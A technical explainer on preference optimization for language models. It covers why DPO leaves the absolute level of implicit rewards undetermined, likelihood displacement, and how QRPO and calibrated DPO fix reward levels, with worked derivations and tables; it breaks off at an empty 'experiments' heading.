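# Absolute-level constraints on implicit rewards in preference optimization

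## What does direct preference optimization leave undetermined?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. DPO makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one, but does not determine whether the better response ends up more or less probable than it was before training. Several later methods add a constraint that determines this, but they differ in where they aim to move the probability.

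### From token probabilities to the DPO loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its probability for a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T:

π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y₁|x) · π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π_θ(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Here π_θ is the policy, the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, with parameters θ. A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so it is easier to use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They are measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by e, about 2.7. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 comparisons from Anthropic's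 HH-RLHF dialogue data. After one pass over the data, the preferred responses had a log-probability of −247.2, or a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Such a response can gain or lose dozens of nats and the model will still almost never produce it word for word.

DPO also needs a reference model π_ref and a set of preference pairs. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

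To get from pairs to a training signal, DPO borrows the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. This assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring y_w depends on the difference between two rewards:

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Rewards of 5 and 3 produce it, and so do rewards of −5 and −7.

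RLHF uses the reward in an objective with two parts. The policy should earn a high average reward, and it should stay close to the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over responses that the policy itself produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β allows larger changes. This problem has an exact solution:

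π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The reason is that the objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π\*). Here Z(x), the partition function, is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and it makes the probabilities in π\* sum to one. The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π_θ equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

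Computing Z(x) exactly would take a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by turning the solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β [log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now put the policy in training in the place of π\*, and call the first term the implicit reward, r̂(y) = β [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]. The Bradley–Terry model needs only a difference of rewards between two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the DPO loss, the negative log-probability of the judge's choice:

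L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))

The margin is the difference inside the brackets, and the level of an implicit reward is its value taken alone. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin.

### What disappears with the partition function

Adding the same constant c to both implicit rewards does not change the margin, because (r̂(y_w) + c) − (r̂(y_l) + c) = r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l), so the loss does not change either. The constant can be any size and can differ from prompt to prompt.

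Direct preference optimization leaves the absolute level of the implicit reward undetermined because it learns from comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions imply the same preferences whenever they differ only by a function of the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) restates this as a limit on what preference data can identify, and a larger dataset does not remove that limit.

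In RLHF with a separate reward model, the unknown constant does not affect the optimal policy, because adding c to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies exp(r/β) and Z(x) by the same factor. In DPO, the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so the constant changes the trained model itself: shifting the rewards of both responses by the same amount means that both become more probable or both become less probable.

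Each term of the DPO loss involves only two of a vast number of possible responses, and the implicit rewards of those two can rise or fall together while the others compensate. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's responses must equal one. This rules out adding a constant to the implicit reward of every response, but it doesn't fix the level for the two being compared. (The level that the RLHF objective would assign depends on Z(x), which dropped out of the loss.) Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, write the remaining freedom as an arbitrary function C(x) and point out that the implicit reward of even the best response can fall throughout training without conflicting with the loss, provided the margin keeps growing.

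Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss also follows from a different training problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. In that problem, if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as the rated ones, the best policy gives every rated response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. The DPO loss is therefore compatible with both the original problem and one whose solution can lower the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses together. The theorem applies to optimal solutions and doesn't describe how the policy changes during training.

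### Three models with the same loss

Each DPO update follows the gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), which favors the chosen response over the rejected one but doesn't determine whether the probability of either rises or falls. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the chosen response's probability can rise while the rejected one's falls, both can rise, with the chosen one's rising more, or the chosen one's can fall.

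| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Chosen implicit reward | Rejected implicit reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| +30 | +10 | +3 | +1 | 2 | 0.127 |
| −20 | −40 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 0.127 |

Most people would expect the model with log-ratios of +10 and −10. Its chosen response is about 22,000 times more probable than under the reference model, and its rejected response is less probable by the same factor. With +30 and +10, the rejected response has become more probable too, by a factor of about 22,000. With −20 and −40, even the chosen response is nearly 500 million times less probable than under the reference model.

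Factors of this size build up from small changes in the probability of each token. In a 200-token response, a loss of 20 nats averages 0.1 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 10% less probable.

Further training does not correct the level, because no term in the loss pulls the model at (−20, −40) toward (+10, −10). The strength of the next update, β · σ(−margin), depends only on the margin, so it is about 0.012 for all three models. The directions of the updates may differ because the models have different parameters.

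### Likelihood displacement

In practice, the average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls during training along with the preference loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this pattern likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven earlier works that report or analyse it, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats it as a critical problem for DPO and related methods.

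Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, a large collection of comparisons labelled by GPT-4. In *Cal-DPO*, they report that the chosen responses' implicit reward fell below zero while the margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing. Sasaki and Sato saw the same pattern in a small GPT-2 model trained for far longer than an ordinary run. Between the first and thousandth passes over its 100 pairs, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap widened from about 12 nats to about 129 because the rejected responses fell faster.

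How persistently chosen responses lose probability seems to depend on the model and the data. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs (passes over the data) on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later epoch. For a much smaller Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figure was 35.57%.

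Training can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and a simple explanation is that the two tend to be alike. They answer the same prompt, often with many of the same tokens, and the same parameters determine both probabilities. An update that makes a phrase less probable in the rejected response also makes it less probable in the chosen response, where it follows nearly the same words.

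Shared wording only roughly predicts displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen responses during training. Sasaki and Sato observe that when two responses open with identical text, the upward and downward pushes on that text cancel. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by similarity and trained on subsets of 512. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict how far the probability of the chosen responses fell. A score based on the model's hidden embeddings (its internal representations of the text so far) ranked the subsets correctly. This suggests that displacement depends on how similar the two responses are in the model's internal representations, and shared tokens are one common source of that similarity. The chosen responses gained probability on the subsets with the lowest scores, so displacement is a tendency of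 DPO on certain data rather than a necessary result of the loss.

When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues showed this with single-token answers by training the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

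The transfer of probability is harder to see with long responses. A pair with probabilities around 10⁻¹⁰⁷ has almost no probability to transfer, and the main effect is on the many other responses that change along with it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured some of these changes on Pythia-410M, a small open model, with Anthropic's dialogue data. Chosen responses lost 11.90 nats of log-probability, rejected responses lost 26.35, and unrelated responses lost even more, at 27.55. The output that the model already rated most probable gained 5.85. The margin grew by 14.45 nats before multiplication by β, which looks healthy but doesn't reveal any of these individual changes. Whether such a fall does any harm depends on which responses gain probability.

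### Kinds of constraint

A loss can fix the absolute level of implicit rewards only if it has a term that depends on a single implicit reward. Methods that include such a term differ in how much they fix.

Some methods set a target value for each implicit reward. Calibrated DPO (Xiao et al.) pushes the chosen response's implicit reward toward a given positive number and the rejected response's toward the negative of that number. Shifting both rewards up or down by the same amount then moves at least one of them away from its target, which changes this loss but not the DPO loss.

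Other methods make zero a fixed origin on the reward scale. The loss in Chen and colleagues' noise contrastive alignment compares each implicit reward with zero instead of with the other response's reward. How far above or below zero a response should lie depends on the rewards in the data.

The weakest requirement sets only a direction. The anchored preference optimization of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues specifies whether the chosen response should rise or fall, but not by how much. One variant raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. Only (+10, −10) fits this among the three models in the table. Another variant lowers the chosen response while keeping it ahead of the rejected one. This fits (−20, −40), the outcome that the other methods are designed to prevent.

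Other remedies keep the DPO loss and add either a log-likelihood term for the chosen response or a hinge penalty. The penalty is zero unless the trained model gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does.

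## What level does the training objective itself prescribe for a response?

The DPO loss leaves the level of an implicit reward open, but the RLHF objective behind it does not. Its solution π\* gives every response a definite probability, and the optimal log-ratio depends on both the reward and the partition function Z(x):

log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The right-hand side is positive only if r(x, y) exceeds β log Z(x). Responses with rewards above this threshold should become more probable than they were under the reference model, and those with rewards below it should become less probable. A response can win a comparison and still be below the threshold.

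### A soft maximum of the reference model's rewards

Because Z(x) averages exp(r/β), high rewards count for much more than low ones, and β log Z(x) acts as a soft maximum. When β is very large, it is close to the mean reward. As β shrinks, it rises toward the highest reward among the responses the reference model can produce. It never falls below the mean, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The objective can therefore require a response to lose probability even when its reward is above the reference model's average.

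Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, show that β log Z(x) also equals the optimal policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. This is the maximum value of the RLHF objective. A response should gain probability only if its reward exceeds that value.

A single preference pair doesn't show how its two responses compare with the others the reference model might write. The three models compared earlier had the same DPO loss at β = 0.1, with chosen log-ratios of +10, +30 and −20. The first would be right if the threshold were 1 below the chosen response's reward, the second if it were 3 below, and the third if it were 2 above.

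### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its mean reward is 0.7. At β = 1,

Z = 0.5 · e⁰ + 0.3 · e¹ + 0.2 · e² ≈ 2.793, and log Z ≈ 1.027

At β = 0.5, log Z is about 2.613 and the threshold β log Z is about 1.306.

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π\* at β = 1 | Log-ratio at β = 1 | π\* at β = 0.5 | Log-ratio at β = 0.5 |
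|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0.037 | −2.613 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 0.163 | −0.613 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | +0.973 | 0.801 | +1.387 |

Response B has an above-average reward, but its probability should fall slightly at β = 1 and by almost half at β = 0.5. It should rise only if β is above about 1.09. The rewards and the reference model are the same in every case, so whether B's probability should rise or fall depends on β, which controls how far the policy can move from the reference model.

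Suppose the training data contains one pair, with B chosen over A. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy lowers the probability of both responses, and the margin is 0.5 × (−0.613 + 2.613) = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards. Another policy, with probabilities of 0.147, 0.650 and 0.203 for A, B and C, has the same margin and the same DPO loss, but it more than doubles the probability of B and leaves C almost unchanged. It scores about 0.89 on the RLHF objective, compared with 1.31 for the optimal policy. Comparisons that included C would distinguish the two policies. They are easy to collect when there are only three responses, but no dataset covers every response a language model could give.

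A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore not necessarily a problem. In this example, B's probability falls because C is better and gains probability. Under DPO, likelihood displacement may instead shift probability to worse responses, because the loss does not control which other responses gain.

### Why Z is hard to estimate

For a language model, Z is hard to estimate by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them with a reward model and averaging exp(r/β), because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's contribution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The responses that contribute most then have rewards around ten standard deviations above the mean, which makes them too rare to appear in any realistic sample.

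Matrenok and colleagues calculated the resulting error. With n samples and a reward standard deviation of σ, the estimate of β log Z has a standard deviation of approximately

(β/√n) · √(exp(σ²/β²) − 1)

when n is very large. At σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about e¹⁰⁰ samples for each prompt, a number with more than forty digits. The difficulty depends on the ratio σ/β. If σ were equal to β, a hundred samples would bring the error in log Z down to about 0.13 nats. Bounded rewards would also help, since they cut off the extreme right tail. But a small β is what lets the policy move far from the reference model, and it is also what makes Z hard to estimate.

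Some methods approximate log Z. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses one that replaces β log Z with the mean reward and measures each update from the latest policy instead of a fixed one. The replacement is accurate when β is large compared with the spread of rewards. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, it would give B a target log-ratio of +0.6 instead of −0.61. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) approximates log Z from a group of sampled responses. It also gives a simpler lower bound on log Z, which is the responses' average reward minus their average log-ratio, with β absorbed into the reward. Before the first update all the log-ratios are zero, so the bound is again the mean reward.

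### A reward with a known partition function

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method that Matrenok and colleagues introduced, changes the reward so that Z has a known value. It replaces the reward of a response with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

q(x, y) = Pr[r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)], with y′ sampled from π_ref

A response at quantile 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the reference model would write. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt and whatever the reward model, simply because a tenth of the responses must lie in the top tenth. The average of exp(q/β) is then an easy integral:

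Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The sum over all possible responses has become a number that depends only on β. QRPO can now regress each implicit reward directly on its optimal value. Its loss for one response is

L_QRPO = [q(x, y) − β log Z_q − β(log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))]²

and training minimizes the average over the dataset. The target for the implicit reward is q − β log Z_q. Calibrated DPO also has numerical targets, but it assumes them, whereas QRPO derives them from the reward. Each response has its own target, so the data need not come in pairs. An update raises a response that is below its target and lowers one that is above it. Once the implicit reward reaches the target, that response contributes no further gradient, whereas the DPO loss always falls a little more if the margin widens.

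Although Z_q is exact, the quantile is an estimate. Before training, QRPO samples between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the reference model, scores them, and estimates the quantile as the fraction that score no higher than the training response. With n samples, the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n), or about 0.09 for a response at quantile 0.91 with ten samples. That is small compared with the error in a direct estimate of Z, but large enough to put some responses on the wrong side of a threshold.

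The quantile also discards the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have the same quantiles as rewards of 0, 1 and 100, so the optimal policy for the quantile is not the optimal policy for the original reward. In the three-response example, the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Summing over them at β = 1 gives a threshold of 0.71, so B should now rise slightly instead of falling. Matrenok and colleagues allow for the lost gaps by applying a further function f to the quantile, with Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. A suitable f can restore a normal distribution, for example. They also prove that for a sufficiently small β, a broad class of increasing functions leads to nearly the same policy once β is adjusted for their scale.

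### How high the threshold rises

Under QRPO, a response should gain probability only if its quantile exceeds β log Z_q. The table gives this threshold for three values of β, along with the formula's log-probability changes for the best and worst possible responses.

| β | Threshold quantile | Share of the reference model's responses that should rise | Target for the best response | Target for the worst response |
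|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% | +2.3 nats | −7.7 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% | +4.6 nats | −95 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1% | +6.9 nats | −993 nats |

Even the best response becomes only about 1/β times more probable, while the log-probability of the worst can fall by nearly 1/β nats. Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, helps explain this asymmetry. Matrenok and colleagues interpret QRPO's optimal policy as an approximation of best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which keeps one response in eleven at β = 0.1 and about one in a thousand at β = 0.001. Best-of-N would discard most of what the reference model writes, so most of those responses should become less probable.

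Matrenok and colleagues checked the thresholds on a preference dataset whose chosen responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and whose rejected responses averaged about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the average targets are log-ratios of +1.4 nats for chosen responses and −3.2 nats for rejected ones. On the evaluation prompts, the chosen responses ended above their reference probability after an initial drop, and the rejected ones ended below it. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger gradient on the rejected responses, which lowers the probability of the chosen ones too until the model learns to separate them. At β of 0.01 and below, where even the average chosen response is under the threshold, both chosen and rejected responses lost probability. When the training responses came from the reference model, they lost probability overall at every β from 0.0001 to 0.1.

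These runs show that the regression moves responses toward their targets, as minimizing its loss should, but not whether those targets make a better model. The paper's own results complicate that question. Its best chat model used β = 0.0003, with a threshold of about 0.998. On that dataset, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference sample, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1. A response that beat the sample had a target of +8.1 nats, and one that lost had a target of about −3,300 nats. If 91% of chosen responses beat their sample, their average target would still be around −290 nats.

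Matrenok and colleagues argue in their main text that absolute targets steer probability toward responses with higher rewards and keep it from drifting to unrelated ones. In the appendix, they are more cautious about small β, where the loss mostly lowers the probability of the training responses. Better responses then gain probability only because the model generalizes from bad responses falling further than good ones, and nothing in the loss controls where the probability goes. They saw models trained this way improve rapidly and then deteriorate sharply, and they consider the regime unsuitable for training on many tasks at once.

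They recommend several rounds with a larger β, replacing the reference model with the latest policy and collecting new responses after each round. For a fixed reward, N rounds at β have the same optimal policy as one round at β/N, because every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). If QRPO recalculates the quantiles against each new reference model, the reward changes and the equality is not exact, but the practical reasons for taking smaller steps still apply.

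### Performance against other methods

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three other algorithms and trained 225 models with each. DPO learned from which of two responses had the higher reward. REBEL fits the difference between two implicit rewards to the difference between the actual rewards, so it uses the size of the gap but doesn't prescribe an absolute level for either response. SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token.

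The chat experiments started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, both already trained to follow instructions. The datasets were UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air, and the responses in Magpie-Air come from a stronger Llama model. For each combination, the researchers tried six ways of preparing the data and nine settings of the learning rate and β, then chose the best model on validation prompts. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers to 805 questions beat those of a GPT-4 model, and its length-controlled score corrects for the advantage of longer answers. In the coding experiment, the score is the average percentage of test cases passed on LeetCode problems.

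| Test | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 ± 0.1 | 49.2 ± 0.1 | 46.3 ± 0.1 | 50.6 ± 0.1 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 ± 0.4 | 47.0 ± 0.2 | 39.5 ± 0.4 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 ± 0.1 | 44.0 ± 0.1 | 40.7 ± 0.1 | 44.4 ± 0.1 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 ± 0.2 | 38.8 ± 0.2 | 31.5 ± 0.2 | 38.8 ± 0.2 |
| Llama, LeetCode | 30.2 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.4 | 26.1 ± 1.8 | 32.7 ± 1.0 |

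The first four rows are length-controlled win rates with standard errors, and the last shows standard deviations over three evaluations. QRPO clearly leads with Llama on chat. With Mistral, it is 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on one dataset and level with DPO and SimPO on the other. Without length control, Mistral trained with QRPO trails DPO on both datasets (46.6% against 49.8%, and 36.7% against 39.0%), with standard errors of just under two points.

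The coding result is encouraging but small. The Llama model passed 20.9% of test cases before this training, so both QRPO and DPO helped a good deal. On the validation problems the two were nearly tied, at 31.6% and 31.7%, and each half of the evaluation set has just over a hundred problems. The error bars don't include variation between training runs, which the researchers lacked the resources to measure.

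QRPO's lead over REBEL, between 3.7 and 10.3 points across the five tests, is the closest thing here to a measurement of what an absolute level adds, since both algorithms use the reward scores. However, REBEL uses the original rewards and QRPO uses their quantiles, which could also affect the results. The comparison also doesn't favor raising the chosen response's probability. All five selected QRPO models used a β of 0.01 or less, with thresholds of at least 0.95, and the chat experiments tried no β above 0.003. In a separate series with Llama on Magpie-Air that included β = 0.1, performance was again best at 0.003.

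### What QRPO needs, and who has used it

DPO requires only a label showing which response in each pair was preferred. QRPO requires a reward for each training response and for the extra samples from the reference model, so it depends on a reward model or another scoring rule, such as a set of software tests. Ranking each training response against the reference samples would be enough, since the quantile uses only their order, but ordinary preference datasets do not contain such rankings.

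Quantiles also lose information when the policy becomes much better than the reference model. A good response and an outstanding one may both beat every reference sample and receive the same quantile of 1. This also happens when the training responses come from a much stronger model. Updating the reference model restores some of the distinction but requires sampling and scoring again.

At least one model release used QRPO. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built under the Swiss AI Initiative, which also supported the research on QRPO. The developers chose QRPO partly because DPO and similar methods can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. QRPO can also do this, but their data selection made it less likely to lower the probability of the better response. On ordinary topics, they paired a response that outscored all ten samples from the starting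 model with one that scored below the 20th percentile of those samples. The better response therefore had an estimated quantile of 1, which is above the threshold at any β.

QRPO's developers also divided β by the length of the response. Starting from a β of 5, this gave an average of about 0.03, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 0.89. A 50-token response should rise in probability if its quantile exceeds 0.77, while a 500-token response needs 0.95. In their tests, QRPO performed about as well as DPO at 8 billion parameters and better at 70 billion.

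The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre announced the next version, Apertus 1.5, on July 24, 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Its preference training uses online DPO instead of QRPO, drawing new pairs from the current policy as training proceeds. The larger model first goes through a stage of ordinary DPO (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The data also changed and the responses became on-policy, so the switch is weak evidence against absolute targets.

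## How does calibrated DPO set a numerical target for each response?

Calibrated DPO sets its targets from ordinary preference pairs, without the reward scores and extra samples that QRPO needs.

Let u be the log-ratio of the chosen response and v that of the rejected one. The loss that Xiao and colleagues propose has a preference term and two squared errors:

L = −log σ(u − v) + (u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))²

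The preference term is the DPO loss without β. The squared errors pull the chosen response's log-ratio, u, toward +1/(2β) and the rejected response's log-ratio, v, toward −1/(2β). Xiao and colleagues call the log-ratio itself the implicit reward, whereas DPO multiplies it by β. On DPO's scale, the targets are +1/2 and −1/2 for any β.

### The assumed rewards

Xiao and colleagues call a policy calibrated if the log-ratio of every response in the data equals r(x, y)/β, its true reward divided by β. When real scores are available, r/β is the target. Otherwise, the winner gets a reward of +1/2 and the loser −1/2. Xiao and colleagues' only justification for these values is that they work well in practice. With them, every pair has the same reward gap of 1, whether the judge found the choice easy or nearly even, and zero lies halfway between the two rewards.

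When calibrated DPO takes its targets from a reward model's scores, the targets depend on where the scores' zero point is. If a reward model gives two responses scores of 8 and 6, their targets at β = 0.1 are +80 and +60 nats, so both should become far more probable. Subtracting 7 from every score changes the targets to +10 and −10. This shift doesn't change the solution to the RLHF objective, but it does change the solution to calibrated DPO, so anyone who uses these scores has to decide which score means that a response's probability should stay the same.

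### The part of the loss that fixes the level

Treating u and v as free numbers, the derivatives of the loss are

∂L/∂u = −σ(v − u) + 2u − 1/β

∂L/∂v = +σ(v − u) + 2v + 1/β

Adding the two derivatives cancels the preference term and leaves 2(u + v). Both derivatives are zero at the minimum, so u = −v there. The minimum lies slightly outside the two targets because the preference term always decreases as the gap widens. At β = 0.1, the difference is about 0.00002 nats.

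A little algebra separates the gap between the responses from their level:

(u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))² = ½(u − v − 1/β)² + ½(u + v)²

The term ½(u − v − 1/β)² depends only on the gap, u − v, so like DPO it does not constrain the level. It is essentially the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method that fits the gap to a fixed number, which is 1/(2β) in IPO's formula. In calibrated DPO, only the term ½(u + v)² constrains the level.

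The level term has no effect at the first step. The chosen and rejected log-ratios, u and v, are both 0, so the derivatives are −(1/2 + 1/β) and +(1/2 + 1/β), and the update points in the same direction as DPO's. The level term starts to act only when u and v are no longer equal and opposite. If both fall, u + v becomes negative and the term pushes both back up.

The three models that DPO could not tell apart at β = 0.1 now have very different losses:

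| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Loss from the gap | Loss from the level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| +30 | +10 | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| −20 | −40 | 50 | 1,800 | 1,850 |

The preference term contributes about two billionths in each case. The targets at this β are +5 and −5, so even the best of the three has overshot them.

### Targets that no policy can reach

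Xiao and colleagues searched five values of β and report using 0.001 in their experiments. The table shows the targets for each value.

| β | Targets (nats) | First-step gradient, squared terms relative to preference term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±5 | 20 times |
| 0.01 | ±50 | 200 times |
| 0.003 | ±167 | 667 times |
| 0.002 | ±250 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | ±500 | 2,000 times |

No probability can exceed one, so the chosen response's log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_ref(y_w|x). If the reference model gives a 300-token response an average loss of one nat per token, the log-ratio can reach at most 300 nats, well short of the target of +500. Even reaching 300 would require the model to write that exact response every time. The chosen responses in Sasaki and Sato's small GPT-2 experiment, at −247 nats, could not have reached even +250. The rejected response's log-ratio can fall without limit, because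 a probability can always get closer to zero.

An unreachable target still gives a direction. Multiplied out, the squared terms equal u² + v² − (u − v)/β plus a constant. At β = 0.001, and with log-ratios in the tens of nats, the linear part dominates. The loss then drives the two responses apart with an almost constant force, whereas the force in DPO fades as the margin widens. The preference term supplies 1/2 of the first-step gradient against 1,000 from the squared terms, and it shrinks from there, so deleting it would change almost nothing. (The optimizer in these experiments, RMSprop, rescales gradients by their recent size, which keeps the factor of 1,000 from turning into enormous steps.)

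The anchor is weak at first in this regime. With log-ratios of −20 and −40, the loss pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 1,040 and the rejected one down with a weight of 920, whereas DPO would weight them equally. The imbalance becomes substantial only after the log-ratios have fallen far. At −61 and −178, roughly the changes that Sasaki and Sato measured over a thousand passes of DPO, the weights would be 1,122 and 644.

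*Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design* (2026), which applies the method to protein sequences, multiplies the calibration term by an adjustable weight λ. Without λ, β determines both the targets and the balance between the terms, though Xiao and colleagues present having no extra setting as an advantage.

### Does it reach the same optimum as RLHF?

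Xiao and colleagues argue that with enough data and a flexible enough model, calibrated DPO, DPO and RLHF all converge to the same policy. But the optimal log-ratio under RLHF is r/β − log Z(x), while the target in calibrated DPO is r/β, so the two agree only if the partition function Z(x) equals one.

With the assumed rewards, Z can be very far from one. Suppose that half of the reference model's responses to a prompt have a reward of +1/2 and the other half −1/2. At β = 0.001, log Z is about 499.3. The RLHF optimum therefore gives the good responses a log-ratio of +0.69, which doubles their probability, and the bad ones −999.3, which all but eliminates them. Calibrated DPO sets the targets at +500 and −500 instead. The gap of 1,000 nats between them is correct, but both targets are about 499 nats too high.

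Using true rewards does not remove the problem. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 had probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The theoretical version of the calibrated loss, which averages over all the reference model's responses instead of two, has its minimum at about 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40. It therefore raises response B from its starting probability of 0.30, although the RLHF optimum lowers it. Subtracting log Z from each target, as QRPO does, would make the two solutions agree.

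The formal support for the claim is the paper's Theorem 2, according to which the theoretical loss is an upper bound on KL(π_θ ‖ π\*), the quantity that RLHF minimizes. The proof starts from a correct inequality:

KL(π_θ ‖ π\*) ≤ KL(π\* ‖ π_θ) + ¼ Σ_y (log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β)²

The sum weights every possible response equally. In the next line, the proof replaces it with an average over responses drawn from the reference model, which weights each squared error by the response's probability. This step would be valid if every response with an error had a reference probability of at least 1/4, but whole responses from a language model are almost never that probable.

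The bound can fail. If all rewards are zero, then Z = 1 and the best policy is the reference model. Suppose π_θ raises the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.5 and shrinks the others in proportion. The true divergence KL(π_θ ‖ π\*) is then 2.76, but the supposed upper bound is 0.69 + 0.52, or about 1.2. The bound is too low because its average over reference responses gives little weight to a response that the reference model almost never writes. This matters for likelihood displacement, where the concern is that probability will move to such responses.

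Even where the bound holds, it is tight at the optimal policy π\* only if Z = 1. Correct normalization makes every squared error at π\* equal to (log Z)², so the loss penalizes π\* whenever Z ≠ 1.

Deriving the training loss from the theoretical loss also requires a small β, so that the chosen response gets essentially all the weight in the preference term. A β of 0.1 is small enough for this, so there is no need to go as low as 0.001. At β = 0.1, the chosen response has 99.995% of the weight, and its target is +5 nats, which is attainable.

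### The experiments

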